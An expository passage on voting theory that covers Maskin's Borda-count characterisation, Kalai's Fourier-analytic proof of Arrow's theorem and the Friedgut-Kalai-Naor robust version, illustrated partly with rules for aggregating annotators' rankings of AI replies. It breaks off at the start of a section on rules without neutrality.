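Maskin wants to keep the protection against vote-splitting while allowing for strength of preference, an aim he had already set out in *A modified version of Arrow's IIA condition* (2020). His modified condition also compares two profiles. The group must rank x against y the same way in both if every voter

1. ranks x against y the same way in both, and
2. places the same number of other alternatives between x and y in both.

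The first requirement alone would give Arrow's IIA. Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025) proposes the name "middle IIA", since a third alternative can matter only by moving into or out of the middle. (A different way to weaken IIA, which some quantitative theorems use, is to let it fail on a small share of profiles.)

The Borda count satisfies the modified condition because the gap between the points a voter gives x and y is one more than the number of alternatives between them. In the five-voter example, two voters move green out of the middle, so the modified condition allows the group's preference to change. In the primary example, Rubio's supporters place nobody between Kasich and Trump before or after moving Rubio, so choosing the candidate with the most first places violates the condition. A similar example shows that runoffs violate it too.

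Maskin then proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies the modified condition, an unrestricted domain, anonymity (the rule treats all voters alike), neutrality (it treats all alternatives alike) and three further conditions:

- *Positive responsiveness*: if x rises relative to y in some voters' rankings, x does not fall relative to y in the group's ranking, and if the two were tied, x now comes out ahead.
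- *Ranking consistency*: if several separate groups of voters all arrive at the same ranking without ties, its top alternative also comes top when the groups vote together.
- *Continuity*: if the group ranks x at least as high as y on a series of profiles that get ever closer to some final profile, it does so on the final profile too.

He assumes that no voter is indifferent between two alternatives and that there is a continuum of voters, so that any share of the electorate can hold any ranking.

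The core of the proof uses only profiles made up of Condorcet's three rankings: a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Suppose a third of the voters hold each. Renaming a as b, b as c and c as a produces the same three rankings in the same shares. So if the group preferred a to b, then by neutrality and anonymity it would also prefer b to c and c to a, which is a cycle. The same argument rules out a preference for b over a, so a and b must tie.

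Let s be the share of voters who prefer a to b. On these profiles, those voters all place a immediately above b, and everyone else places b two places above a, so by the modified condition the result for a and b depends only on s. Since a and b tie when s is two thirds, positive responsiveness implies that a wins when s is larger and b wins when it is smaller. The Borda count gives the same result, because a's lead per voter is s − 2(1 − s) = 3s − 2, which is positive exactly when s is above two thirds. Arrow's original IIA would have been enough here, since on these profiles a voter's order of a and b determines how many alternatives lie between them. Ranking consistency and continuity extend the result to all other profiles.

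Under the Borda count, the winner can depend on which options are on the list. In the five-voter example, blue wins if green is absent and red wins if green is present. Marginal Revolution concludes that only the Borda count both measures strength of preference and avoids spoilers, but this holds only for Maskin's narrow sense of "spoiler". He counts a candidate as a spoiler if the winner changes when some voters move that candidate from last place to first. Green is not a spoiler in this sense because nobody ranks it first.

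### Replies to Maskin

Some of the conditions matter more than they seem to. Gendler showed in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (2024) that, with exactly three alternatives, rules far from the Borda count can satisfy the modified condition together with anonymity, neutrality, Pareto and positive responsiveness. Maskin's paper includes one of Gendler's rules, which satisfies every condition except ranking consistency. It divides the six possible rankings into two families, the three from Condorcet's paradox and their reversals. It then adds up Borda points after multiplying each voter's points by the sum of 6 and the share of the electorate in that voter's family, so voters in the larger family count for slightly more.

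For example, suppose 39 voters rank a, c, b, 41 rank b, a, c, and 20 rank b, c, a. The Borda count puts b ahead of a by 122 to 119. The first two groups belong to the same family, which makes up 80% of the electorate, so the rule multiplies their points by 6.8 and those of the last group by 6.2. This puts a ahead of b by 809.2 to 805.6. The rule has little obvious appeal, but it shows that for three alternatives the modified condition does not lead to the Borda count unless ranking consistency is also assumed.

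With four or more alternatives, a stronger result than Maskin's holds. Gendler (2024), in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, assumes only an unrestricted domain, the modified condition, anonymity and neutrality. For any finite number of voters, only three rules satisfy these conditions: the Borda count, its reverse, and the rule that always declares a tie among all the alternatives. The Pareto condition eliminates the last two. The proof needs neither ranking consistency nor continuity. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, also extend Maskin's result to finitely many voters, replacing continuity with a requirement that small changes in voters' preferences not affect the outcome too much.

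These replies all accept the modified condition. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, weaken IIA differently. They prove that only Split Cycle satisfies their condition, Coherent IIA, together with five widely accepted ones. Split Cycle starts from the pairwise majorities and discards the narrowest win in each cycle. In the five-voter example there is no cycle, and blue beats both red and green by 3 to 2, so Split Cycle chooses blue where the Borda count chooses red.

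## Neutrality, rational outcomes and the Fourier proof

IIA makes aggregation rules much easier to study because a separate function determines the result for each pair of alternatives. As in the earlier proof, these functions are f(x) for a against b, g(y) for b against c, and h(z) for c against a, where x, y and z list the voters' signs for those pairs. All three are *Boolean functions*, which turn n yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. We now write the signs as +1 and −1 so that we can multiply and average them.

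One further condition reduces the three functions to one. A rule is *neutral* if it treats all alternatives alike, so that renaming them renames the outcome and changes nothing else. Suppose we rename a as b, b as c and c as a. Votes that were about a and b are now about b and c, and the group must decide them the same way, so g = f. By the same reasoning h = g. Now suppose we swap only the names a and b. Every voter's sign for that pair flips, so the group's sign must flip too:

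f(−x) = −f(x)

Here −x is the list x with every sign reversed. Mathematicians call a function with this property *odd*.

A neutral rule that satisfies IIA is therefore determined by a single odd function f. Its outcome is *rational*, meaning it contains no cycle, exactly when f(x), f(y) and f(z) are not all equal.

With three voters, IIA alone leaves about 16.8 million rules. The eight combinations of votes form four opposite pairs, and an odd function's value on one member of a pair fixes its value on the other, so neutrality leaves only 2^4 = 16 rules. Six of these copy or reverse one voter's vote. Eight take a majority vote after reversing the votes of a fixed set of voters, possibly empty. The remaining two multiply the three signs and use the result or its reverse.

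### What neutrality requires and excludes

A neutral voting rule treats all alternatives alike, while an *anonymous* one treats all voters alike. A dictatorship is neutral, because the dictator's favourite wins whichever alternative that is, but it isn't anonymous. A club that changes its constitution only with two-thirds support is anonymous but not neutral, because its rule favours the existing text. Majority voting among an odd number of people is both neutral and anonymous.

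A rule is *balanced* if each side of every pair wins half the time when people vote at random. Under IIA every neutral rule is balanced, because reversing everyone's ranking reverses the group's preference on every pair. Keller (2009), in *On The Probability of a Rational Outcome for Generalized Social Welfare Functions*, gives an example of a balanced rule that is not neutral. The group copies one voter on two pairs and does the opposite on the third, so each side still wins half the time. Suppose the third pair is c against a. When the voter ranks a, b, c, the group prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. The ranking c, b, a gives the opposite cycle, so two of the voter's six possible rankings lead to a cycle.

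Neutrality excludes some rules that a developer might want. Suppose the alternatives are replies to a dangerous request, and the rule always ranks a refusal first and orders the rest by the annotators' majority vote. This rule isn't neutral, because it treats the refusal differently from the other replies. If there are two other replies, it is also one of the rules described earlier that satisfy IIA and never produce a cycle but violate the Pareto condition.

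A milder version satisfies Pareto. The refusal R beats another reply unless every annotator prefers the other reply, and a majority decides between the other two replies, A and B. Suppose one annotator ranks the three replies A, R, B and two rank them B, A, R. The group then prefers B to A by majority, A to R unanimously, and R to B because one annotator does, so its preferences form a cycle.

Such cycles are rare in larger groups. Under this rule, a cycle can occur only if every annotator prefers A to R or every annotator prefers B to R. If n annotators rank the replies at random, this happens with probability at most 2^(1−n), which is less than one in a million for 21 annotators. Yet no annotator is close to being a dictator, since a majority decides between A and B. So a rule can satisfy IIA and Pareto and almost never produce a cycle without being close to dictatorial. A quantitative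 version of Arrow's theorem must either list such rules as exceptions or exclude them, which assuming neutrality does.

A developer can protect refusals without giving up neutrality by first removing dangerous replies from the list and then applying a neutral rule to the rest. Someone still has to judge which replies are dangerous, but that judgment is no longer part of the aggregation rule.

Combined with IIA, neutrality also prevents a rule from considering what a dispute is about. Suppose a rich man wants to take his poor neighbour's savings and to paint his own house a colour the neighbour dislikes. If each other person sides with the same man in both disputes, the rule must also favour the same man in both. Someone who believes in property rights, or in helping the poor, could reasonably object to that.

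### The Fourier expansion

The combinatorial proof of Arrow's theorem shows that a non-dictatorial rule fails on some profile. In *A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and Arrow's theorem*, Kalai (2002) found a formula for how often it fails. The formula depends on writing the rule f as a polynomial in the votes. In *Some Topics in Analysis of Boolean Functions*, O'Donnell (2008) introduces the method with majority voting among three people.

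The expression (1 + x₁)/2 equals 1 when x₁ is +1 and 0 when x₁ is −1, while (1 − x₁)/2 does the reverse. If we multiply three such factors, one for each voter, the product equals 1 on a single combination of votes and 0 on the other seven. For example,

(1 + x₁)/2 × (1 + x₂)/2 × (1 − x₃)/2

equals 1 only when the votes are +, +, −. We write down one product for each of the eight combinations, multiply each by the majority's decision on that combination, and add them up. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

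Maj(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

On the votes +, +, −, this gives ½ + ½ − ½ + ½ = 1, as it should.

The same procedure works for every Boolean function. No squares appear, because xᵢ² is always 1, so the polynomial has one term for each set S of voters:

f(x) = Σ f̂(S) x_S, summed over all sets S

Here x_S is the product of the signs of the voters in S, or 1 if S is empty. This polynomial is the *Fourier expansion* of f, and the numbers f̂(S) are its *Fourier coefficients*. The *level* of a coefficient is the number of voters in S, written |S|. For majority voting among three voters, each single voter has coefficient ½, the set of all three has −½, and every other coefficient is 0.

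Suppose each vote is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. Then x_S averages to 0 for every set S except the empty one. When we multiply x_S by x_T, the votes of voters in both sets are squared and become 1, so only the votes of voters in exactly one set remain. So x_S x_T averages to 1 if S and T are the same set and to 0 otherwise.

If we multiply f(x) by x_S and take the average, only f̂(S) remains. For a single voter, the coefficient is therefore the probability that the group's decision matches that person's vote, minus the probability that it doesn't. In a majority vote among three, each voter is on the winning side three quarters of the time, so each voter's coefficient is ¾ − ¼ = ½.

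If we multiply f(x) by itself and take the average, the result is the sum of the squared coefficients. Since f(x)² is always 1, we get *Parseval's theorem* for Boolean functions:

Σ f̂(S)² = 1

We can treat the squared coefficients as a probability distribution over sets of voters (O'Donnell and Tan, *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, 2012). The *weight* at level k, Wk, is the sum of the squared coefficients of all sets of k voters, so the *level-1 weight* W1 is the total for single voters. Majority voting among three voters has W1 = ¾ and W3 = ¼, while a dictatorship has W1 = 1.

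An odd function has no weight at even levels. If S contains an even number of voters, reversing every vote leaves x_S unchanged but flips the sign of f(x), so the contributions of x and −x to the average of f(x)x_S cancel.

### Kalai's formula

Kalai's formula assumes that each voter independently picks one of the six rankings with equal probability, which social choice theorists call the *impartial culture* assumption. O'Donnell concedes that it may seem unrealistic but defends it as a basis for comparing rules when nothing else is known. The assumption does not weaken the exact theorem, because every profile has a positive probability, so if the probability of a paradox is zero, no profile produces one.

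The derivation starts from an algebraic test for a cycle. For any three signs p, q and r, the expression

¼(1 + pq + qr + rp)

equals 1 if the signs are all equal. If they are not, one of them differs from the other two, so two of the products are −1 and the third is +1, and the expression equals 0. Setting p = f(x), q = f(y) and r = f(z) and taking the average gives the probability of a paradox. The three products have the same average, because random rankings treat all pairs alike, so

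probability of a paradox = ¼ + ¾ × average of f(x)f(y)

Next we replace f(x) and f(y) by their Fourier expansions, which produces terms of the form f̂(S) f̂(T) x_S y_T. If voter i belongs to S but not to T, the sign xᵢ appears in the product without yᵢ. It averages to 0 and is independent of the other voters' signs, so the whole term averages to 0. The same happens if a voter belongs to T but not to S. Only the terms with S = T remain, and each contains a factor xᵢyᵢ for every voter in S.

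The average of xᵢyᵢ is −1/3. A voter's signs for a against b and for b against c agree in only two of the six rankings, the ones with b in the middle (a > b > c and c > b > a). They differ in the other four, so the average is (2 − 4)/6. If someone prefers a to b, then b is more likely to be low in their ranking, and the probability that they prefer b to c drops from one half to one third.

Voters choose independently, so the average for a set S is −1/3 multiplied by itself once for each voter in S. This gives Kalai's formula:

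probability of a paradox = ¼ + ¾ Σ (−1/3)^|S| f̂(S)²

For a neutral rule, only odd levels contribute:

probability of a paradox = ¼ − ¼W1 − (1/36)W3 − (1/324)W5 − …

So for a neutral rule, the probability of an irrational outcome is always below one quarter, and Fourier weight at level 1 reduces it far more than the same weight at any other level.

For a dictator, W1 = 1 and the probability is ¼ − ¼ = 0. For majority voting among three, it is

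¼ − ¼ × ¾ − (1/36) × ¼ = 1/18

We can check this by counting. Three voters can produce 216 profiles. A majority cycle occurs when each voter holds a different one of Condorcet's three rankings, or a different one of their reversals. Each set of three rankings can be distributed among the voters in six ways, so 12 of the 216 profiles, or 1/18, contain a cycle.

The formula covers all 16 neutral rules for three voters:

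| Rule | Number of rules | W1 | W3 | Probability of a paradox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy or reverse one voter | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority, with some fixed set of votes reversed | 8 | ¾ | ¼ | 1/18 |
| Product of the three signs, or its reverse | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2/9 |

Majority voting becomes more likely to produce a cycle as voters are added. Going from three voters to five lowers W1 from 48/64 to 45/64 and raises the probability of a cycle to 5/72, about 6.9%. The probability approaches about 8.8% in very large electorates.

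The figure of −1/3 depends on the rankings being equally likely. Keller extended the formula to populations in which every ranking is as common as its reverse. If a share α of voters rank a, b, c and the same share rank c, b, a, the average of xᵢyᵢ is 4α − 1. The other two pairs of signs have their own averages. If b is a compromise that two thirds of voters place in the middle, and a and c are each placed there by one sixth, the three averages are 1/3, −2/3 and −2/3. The probability of a paradox under majority voting with three voters is then 1/36, half its value when all rankings are equally likely.

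### The exact theorem

Kalai used the formula to prove Arrow's theorem for neutral rules. Suppose a neutral rule for three alternatives satisfies IIA and never produces a cycle. The probability of a paradox is zero, so by the formula

Σ (−1/3)^|S| f̂(S)² = −1/3

The left side is a weighted average of the numbers (−1/3)^|S|, because the squared coefficients sum to 1. These numbers are 1 at level 0, −1/3 at level 1, 1/9 at level 2, −1/27 at level 3, and so on. The smallest is −1/3, which occurs only at level 1. An average can equal the smallest of its numbers only if all the weight is on that number, so W1 = 1.

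The polynomial therefore has no products of votes in it:

f(x) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ, with a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ² = 1

If voter i switches from −1 to +1 and nobody else changes, f changes by 2aᵢ. But f is always +1 or −1, so it can only change by 0, 2 or −2, and aᵢ must be 0, 1 or −1. Since the squares sum to 1, exactly one coefficient is not zero. So f(x) is either xᵢ or −xᵢ for some voter i, and the group always copies or always reverses that voter. The formula gives the same result in both cases because it contains only squares, but the Pareto condition rules out reversing.

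Neutrality isn't one of Arrow's conditions, but O'Donnell gives a short argument that, under IIA, the Pareto condition and the absence of cycles already imply it for three alternatives. We start again with three functions f, g and h, and take any list x of votes on a against b. Let every voter's sign for b against c be the opposite of their sign in x, and let all voters have the same sign for c against a, equal to f(x). Each voter now has at least one plus and one minus, so these are proper rankings. By Pareto, the group's sign for c against a is also f(x). To avoid a cycle, the remaining sign must be different:

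g(−x) = −f(x)

Applying the same argument to the other pairs gives h(−x) = −g(x) and f(−x) = −h(x). By the first two equations, h(x) = −g(−x) = f(x), and by the last two, f(x) = −h(−x) = g(x). So all three functions are the same, and the first equation becomes f(−x) = −f(x). The Fourier proof therefore covers Arrow's theorem for three alternatives, and the extension to more alternatives works as before.

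This argument relies on profiles in which everyone agrees about one pair. In a large group such profiles are very rare, and the milder refusal rule can produce a cycle only on them. So the argument applies to rules that *never* produce a cycle, but not to rules that *almost* never do.

Keller describes how to weaken the assumption from neutrality to balance. With three separate functions f, g and h, products such as f̂(S)ĝ(S) replace the squares in the formula. If the functions are balanced, the average of f(x)g(y) is at least −1/3, and so are the averages for the other two pairs. The probability of a paradox is zero only if all three averages equal −1/3, which requires f, g and h all to copy or all to reverse the same voter. The method does not carry over directly to unbalanced rules, because the coefficients at level 0 are no longer zero. Keller shows that a proof of this kind would then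 have to account for the signs of the coefficients as well as their sizes.

### Misrecorded votes

Kalai's formula also connects paradoxes with errors in recording votes. Let w be the list −y. Since xᵢyᵢ averages −1/3, xᵢwᵢ averages +1/3. So w has the same relation to x as a copy made by a faulty voting machine that flips each vote with probability 1/3. Let q be the probability that the machine still announces the right winner, so that f(w) = f(x). Because f is odd, f(y) = −f(w), and the formula simplifies to

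probability of a paradox = 1 − (3/2)q

For a dictator, q is 2/3, so the probability of an irrational outcome is 0. For majority voting among three, q is 17/27, or about 63%, which gives 1/18 again. Since a probability can't be negative, q can't exceed 2/3 for any neutral rule. At this error rate, therefore, no neutral rule resists recording errors better than copying a single voter. According to *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions* (2014), the same is true of all balanced rules whenever the machine flips each vote with a fixed probability between 0 and one half. The paper adds that only copying or reversing one voter does equally well.

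This is consistent with Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes that voters lean towards the correct answer, so a large group usually has a comfortable majority. Here they vote at random, so close results are common, and a few errors can overturn them.

### Machine-checked versions

Roos (2024), in *Analysis of Boolean functions, Arrow's theorem*, announced a machine-checked version of Kalai's proof in Lean, a programming language in which software can verify every step of a mathematical argument. The project began as an exercise in learning Lean. Its page, Reservoir's *Analysis of Boolean functions in Lean*, lists earlier machine-checked proofs of more general forms of Arrow's theorem, written in Mizar, Isabelle and Lean. These earlier proofs follow combinatorial arguments by the economist John Geanakoplos.

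A second Lean version of the Fourier proof is part of TCSlib, a library of theoretical computer science developed at the University of California, Berkeley. It proves that if an odd function satisfies unanimity and never produces a cycle on three alternatives, it copies one voter. The documentation, TCSLib's *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem via Kalai's Fourier Analysis*, explains oddness as the requirement that a group which prefers a to b must not also prefer b to a, but oddness is a stronger assumption. A rule that always ranks refusal first meets this requirement, yet the function it uses to compare refusal with another reply is constant and therefore not odd. Extending the Lean theorem to Arrow's own conditions also requires O'Donnell's argument that a rule which satisfies IIA and Pareto and never produces a cycle must use the same odd function for every pair.

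## The robust theorem: almost always rational means almost dictatorial

Kalai's formula gives the probability of a cycle under any neutral rule, including those that rarely produce cycles. Kalai showed that a neutral rule with a cycle on only one profile in a hundred is always close to a dictatorship. So a committee willing to accept that many cycles still couldn't use a neutral rule that gives every member real influence.

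*Robust theorem.* Suppose a neutral rule for three alternatives satisfies IIA, and each voter independently picks one of the six rankings with equal probability. If the outcome is rational with probability at least 1 − δ, then the function f that decides each pair agrees with one voter's vote, or with the opposite of one voter's vote, on all but a fraction Kδ of the possible lists of votes. The constant K is the same for every rule and every number of voters.

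Arrow's exact theorem guarantees only that at least one bad profile exists, but the robust theorem stays informative in large groups because K does not grow with n. The robust theorem also holds for more than three alternatives, because under neutrality the same f decides every pair, and a random ranking of many alternatives gives a random ranking of any three of them.

The proof first shows that if cycles are rare, then W1, the weight on single voters, is close to 1. It then shows that if W1 is close to 1, one voter has nearly all of that weight.

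### From rare cycles to weight on single voters

For a neutral rule, Kalai's formula says that

probability of a rational outcome = ¾ + ¼W1 + (1/36)W3 + (1/324)W5 + …

The weights sum to 1, so the levels above the first share a total of 1 − W1. That weight raises the probability most if it is all at level 3. O'Donnell and Tan use this to get an upper limit:

probability of a rational outcome ≤ ¾ + ¼W1 + (1/36)(1 − W1) = 7/9 + (2/9)W1

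If the left side is at least 1 − δ, then W1 is at least 1 − 4.5δ. A paradox rate of 1% therefore requires W1 to be at least 0.955.

The limit is exact for three voters, because there are no levels above the third, and it is still close for larger groups. The higher levels can't lower the probability of a rational outcome, so the paradox rate is at most ¼(1 − W1), and 1 − W1 is always between 4 and 4.5 times the paradox rate. When the paradox rate is exactly 1%, W1 is between 0.955 and 0.96.

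### The Friedgut-Kalai-Naor theorem

In the exact proof, W1 was 1, and a short argument about switching one vote showed that only one coefficient was nonzero. That argument fails when W1 is 0.955, and nothing shown so far rules out a thousand voters each having a squared coefficient of 0.000955.

Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Assaf Naor ruled this out in 2002. They proved that if a Boolean function has nearly all its weight on levels 0 and 1, it is close to a constant, to one voter's vote or to the reverse of that vote. The proof below follows *FKN, first proof, rewritten* (Friedgut, Kalai and Naor, 2021), a cleaner version of their original proof, but codes votes as +1 and −1.

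*The linear part.* Write aᵢ for voter i's coefficient and keep only the terms of f that contain a single vote:

ℓ(x) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ

The average of ℓ² is the sum of the squared coefficients, which is W1. The average of f(x)ℓ(x) is also W1, because the average of f(x)xᵢ is aᵢ. Since f is always +1 or −1, f(x)ℓ(x) is at most |ℓ(x)|. So the average of |ℓ| is at least W1.

This means that |ℓ| is usually close to 1:

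average of (|ℓ| − 1)² = W1 − 2 × (average of |ℓ|) + 1 ≤ 1 − W1

When W1 is near 1, the right side is small, so ℓ² must be near 1 for most lists of votes.

*Why one coefficient dominates.* By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small independent terms roughly follows a bell curve, which is highest at zero, so its absolute value varies a lot. The ratio of its average absolute value to its standard deviation is roughly √(2/π), or about 0.798. A single term that is either +s or −s always has absolute value s, so its ratio is 1.

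An inequality by König, Schütt and Tomczak-Jaegermann, which Friedgut and his co-authors cite without proving, covers every case in between. If M is the largest of the |aᵢ|, then

average of |ℓ| ≤ 0.798 × √W1 + 0.202 × M

where 0.202 is 1 − √(2/π). We already know that the left side is at least W1, so

M ≥ (W1 − 0.798 × √W1) / 0.202

M is therefore at least 1 − 3(1 − W1), so if W1 is near 1, one coefficient must be near 1 or −1.

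A voter's coefficient is the probability that the group's choice matches that voter's, minus the probability that it doesn't. The group therefore differs from the dominant voter, or from that voter's reverse, on a share (1 − M)/2 of inputs. This share is at most 1.5(1 − W1), which is at most 6.75δ, so the robust theorem holds with K = 7.

The full theorem also allows weight at level 0, which neutral rules don't have. Friedgut and his co-authors reduce that case to the balanced one by adding an imaginary voter. The group uses f(x) if this voter votes + and −f(−x) if the vote is −. The new function is odd and has the same total weight above level 1 as f. If the imaginary voter dominates the new function, the original f is close to a constant.

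### Other proofs of the same step

Minzer (2021), in *18.218 Topics in Combinatorics Spring 2021*, and Mossel both work with the square of the linear part directly:

ℓ(x)² = W1 + 2 × (sum of aᵢaⱼxᵢxⱼ over all pairs of voters)

Since ℓ² is usually near 1, the sum over pairs must usually be near 0. With its factor of 2, that sum has mean square 2(W1² − Σaᵢ⁴). If this is small, Σaᵢ⁴ is almost as large as (Σaᵢ²)², which is possible only if one voter accounts for nearly all of Σaᵢ².

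A quantity can be near 0 on most inputs and still have a large average square if it is enormous on a few. Mossel rules this out with *hypercontractivity*, a family of inequalities that limit how much the size of a low-degree polynomial in random signs can be concentrated on a few inputs. The resulting bound on the average square is 10,000 times 1 − W1, so the conclusion is informative only when W1 is extremely close to 1.

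*On Some Extensions of the FKN Theorem* (Jendrej, Oleszkiewicz and Wojtaszczyk, 2015) gives a much better bound with an elementary argument. Divide the voters into two groups and split ℓ into the corresponding sums X and Y. Since Y and −Y are equally likely, |X + Y| and |X − Y| have the same distribution. Their average is always the larger of |X| and |Y|. The paper uses these facts to show that the smaller of the variances of X and Y is at most 2.78 times the variance of |ℓ|.

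We call that limit T and take a smallest group of voters whose squared coefficients add up to more than T. The voters outside the group then have a total of at most T. If we remove any one member, the rest of the group also has a total of at most T, because no smaller group has a total above T. So all the voters except that member have a combined total of at most 2T. The variance of |ℓ| is at most 1 − W1, so 2T is at most about 5.6(1 − W1).

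### The best constant

Let p be the share of inputs on which the group's choice differs from the closest voter's vote, or from the reverse of that vote if that is closer. That voter's coefficient has absolute value 1 − 2p, so W1 is at least (1 − 2p)², and p is therefore at least (1 − W1)/4. This means the factor of 1.5 above can't be lowered below ¼.

Jendrej and colleagues proved that the constant ¼ is correct when W1 is close to 1. They showed that p is at most (1 − W1)/4 plus a correction of order (1 − W1)² log(1/(1 − W1)), which becomes negligible by comparison as W1 approaches 1. They note that O'Donnell obtained the same bound independently. Combined with W1 ≥ 1 − 4.5δ, the bound lowers K to about 1.125 for small δ.

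To get a figure for a particular paradox rate, we need the correction term in full. Suppose the closest voter is voter 1 and votes +. The others then overturn this vote on a share p of their possible votes, and their own coefficients come entirely from this small set. A standard inequality called Chang's lemma limits the sum of their squared coefficients to 8p² ln(1/p), so

W1 ≤ (1 − 2p)² + 8p² ln(1/p)

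*On Average Distance, Level-1 Fourier Weight, and Chang's Lemma* (Yu, 2025) derives a bound of this kind and then sharpens it. Even the unsharpened bound limits p to about 1.3% when W1 is 0.955, compared with 6.6% from the simpler proof. So if a neutral rule produces cycles on 1% of profiles, one voter's vote, or its reverse, predicts the result for any given pair at least 98.7% of the time. It predicts the whole ranking at least 96% of the time, since the ranking involves only three pairs.

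Some rules are nearly but not exactly dictatorial. Suppose a committee of eight follows its chair on every pair unless the other seven all disagree with the chair. This rule is neutral and satisfies IIA and Pareto. When people vote at random, the seven overturn the chair on 1 pair in 128, or 0.78%.

If the chair ranks a, b, c, the group has a cycle only when the seven overturn the preference for a over c and leave the other two standing. All seven must prefer c to a, but they must not all rank a last or all rank c first. The probability of this is

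(1/2)^7 − 2 × (1/3)^7 + (1/6)^7

which is about 0.69%. The paradox rate and the share of overturned votes are almost equal, so the theorem is right to make the second proportional to the first. With only two other members, the same rule is ordinary majority voting among three.

### Who proved what

*Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions* credits Kalai with the formula and with using it to prove the robust version of Arrow's theorem. The proof relies on a stability theorem by Friedgut, Kalai and Naor, known as the FKN theorem.

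People sometimes credit the robust theorem to Friedgut alone, which invites confusion with a different result, Friedgut's junta theorem. A voter's *influence* is the probability that changing their vote would change the outcome when everyone votes at random. The junta theorem, stated in *On the Analysis of Boolean Functions and Fourier-Entropy-Influence Conjecture* (2023), is that if the influences of all voters have a small sum, the voting rule is close to one that depends on only a few voters. The number of voters in that few depends on the sum and on the accuracy required, but not on the size of the electorate. This isn't enough for a robust version of Arrow's theorem, because a rule that depends on a few voters could be a majority vote among three of them, which is not a dictatorship.

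The 2002 paper gave two proofs that one coefficient dominates. According to Jendrej and colleagues, one of them had a gap, because it worked only if one already knew that a single voter had most of the weight. Guy Kindler and Shmuel Safra repaired that proof. The other proof, which is the one followed above, did not depend on the flawed argument.

### Rules that treat all voters alike

The 7/9 bound also shows how often cycles must occur when the rule treats all voters alike. Suppose every voter has the same coefficient a. Then W1 = na², and the sum of the coefficients, na, is the average of f(x)(x₁ + … + xₙ). This average is largest when f always has the same sign as the sum of the votes, as it does under majority voting. So among neutral rules that treat all voters alike, majority voting has the largest W1.

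In a large group, the average size of x₁ + … + xₙ is about √(2n/π). Dividing its square by n gives a W1 of about 2/π, or 0.637. The paradox rate of any such rule is therefore at least (2/9)(1 − 0.637), or about 8.1%. W1 can be a little higher in smaller groups, so the bound is lower: 5.6% for three voters, 6.6% for five and 8.0% for 101.

The argument requires only equal coefficients, so it also covers two-tier systems with equal districts. Suppose nine voters form three districts of three, each district decides by majority vote, and a majority of districts decides the outcome. Each voter's coefficient is ½ × ½ = ¼, so W1 is 9/16 and the paradox rate is at least 9.7%. The actual rate is about 10.1%.

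The coefficients don't need to be equal either. If no voter's coefficient exceeds 0.1 in size, the inequality used in the proof above implies that W1 is at most 0.68 and the paradox rate is at least 7.2%. A coefficient of 0.1 means the group sides with that voter 55% of the time. *A Sharp Small-Coefficient Variant of Khintchine's Inequality and the Sharp π/2 Theorem* (Yu, 2026) showed that if the largest coefficient is a small number θ, W1 can exceed 2/π by at most order θ², whereas earlier bounds allowed order θ. For majority voting, the excess is about θ²/2, so order θ² is the best possible.

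The 8.1% minimum is slightly below the 8.8% paradox rate of majority voting in very large groups because the 7/9 bound treats all weight above level 1 as if it were at level 3, while majority voting has some weight at every odd level. Mossel, O'Donnell and Krzysztof Oleszkiewicz proved the Majority Is Stablest theorem in 2005. It implies that no neutral rule in which every voter has very little influence can have a paradox rate noticeably below 8.8%.

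So a neutral rule with a paradox rate of 9% need not resemble a dictatorship. With 10,001 voters, the result of majority voting matches any given voter's choice only about 50.4% of the time. A 9% rate guarantees only that W1 is at least 0.595, and majority voting has a W1 of 0.637. The table shows what the simple proof guarantees at different paradox rates.

| Paradox rate | W1 is at least | The group's choice on a pair matches some voter, or that voter's reverse, at least |
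|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9955 | 99.3% of the time |
| 1% | 0.955 | 93% |
| 3% | 0.865 | 80% |
| 5% | 0.775 | 68% |
| 8% | 0.64 | 50.4% |
| 9% | 0.595 | no guarantee |

The guarantee disappears at about 8.1%, where W1 can be as low as 2/π. It is already weak at 5%, where one voter must have a noticeable influence but others may have influence too.

### What the theorem assumes

*Uniform, independent rankings.* The theorem measures both the paradox rate and the closeness to one voter as if people ranked the alternatives independently and uniformly at random, but real profiles can look very different. If the seven ordinary members of the committee always agree with one another and never with the chair, the group never follows the chair, even though the rule is nearly dictatorial by the theorem's measure. Majority voting may rarely produce cycles in a population whose preferences have common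 structure. A developer who finds cycles on 1% of prompts therefore can't conclude that one annotator is deciding the results. That conclusion would require a 1% cycle rate on random rankings.

*Exact IIA.* The theorem doesn't cover the Borda count, which never produces a cycle and is nowhere near a dictatorship.

The theorem assumes exact neutrality, which the milder refusal rule from the previous section lacks. That rule almost never produces a cycle in large groups, yet it is not close to a dictatorship. It compares a refusal with other replies by a nearly constant function, and the Friedgut-Kalai-Naor theorem allows such functions as well as dictatorships. The weaker assumption of balance would also exclude the rule. In the version that Mossel presents, each pair can have its own balanced function, and if cycles almost never occur, all three functions must be close to the same voter's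 preference or its reverse. Later theorems by Mossel and Keller drop balance as well, so their exceptions include rules like this one.

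## Quantitative theorems without neutrality or with weaker independence

The milder refusal rule orders replies by majority vote but lets a refusal lose only to a reply that every annotator prefers. In a large group, it almost never produces a cycle, yet it is not close to a dictatorship. A quantitative theorem without neutrality therefore needs a weaker conclusion, namely that a rule that satisfies IIA and almost never produces a cycle is close to some rule that satisfies IIA and never produces one. With three alternatives, every such cycle-free rule copies one voter's ranking, reverses it, or always puts the same alternative at the top or bottom. The milder refusal rule is close to one that always ranks the refusal first.

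The *distance* between two rules is the share of profiles on which their results differ. Except where noted, each voter picks a ranking independently and uniformly at random.

### Without neutrality

For neutral rules, the distance from a dictatorship or its reverse is at most a constant times the paradox rate. Keller showed that no constant works for all rules. His example is the milder refusal rule with an odd number n of annotators, who compare a refusal R with two other replies, A and B.

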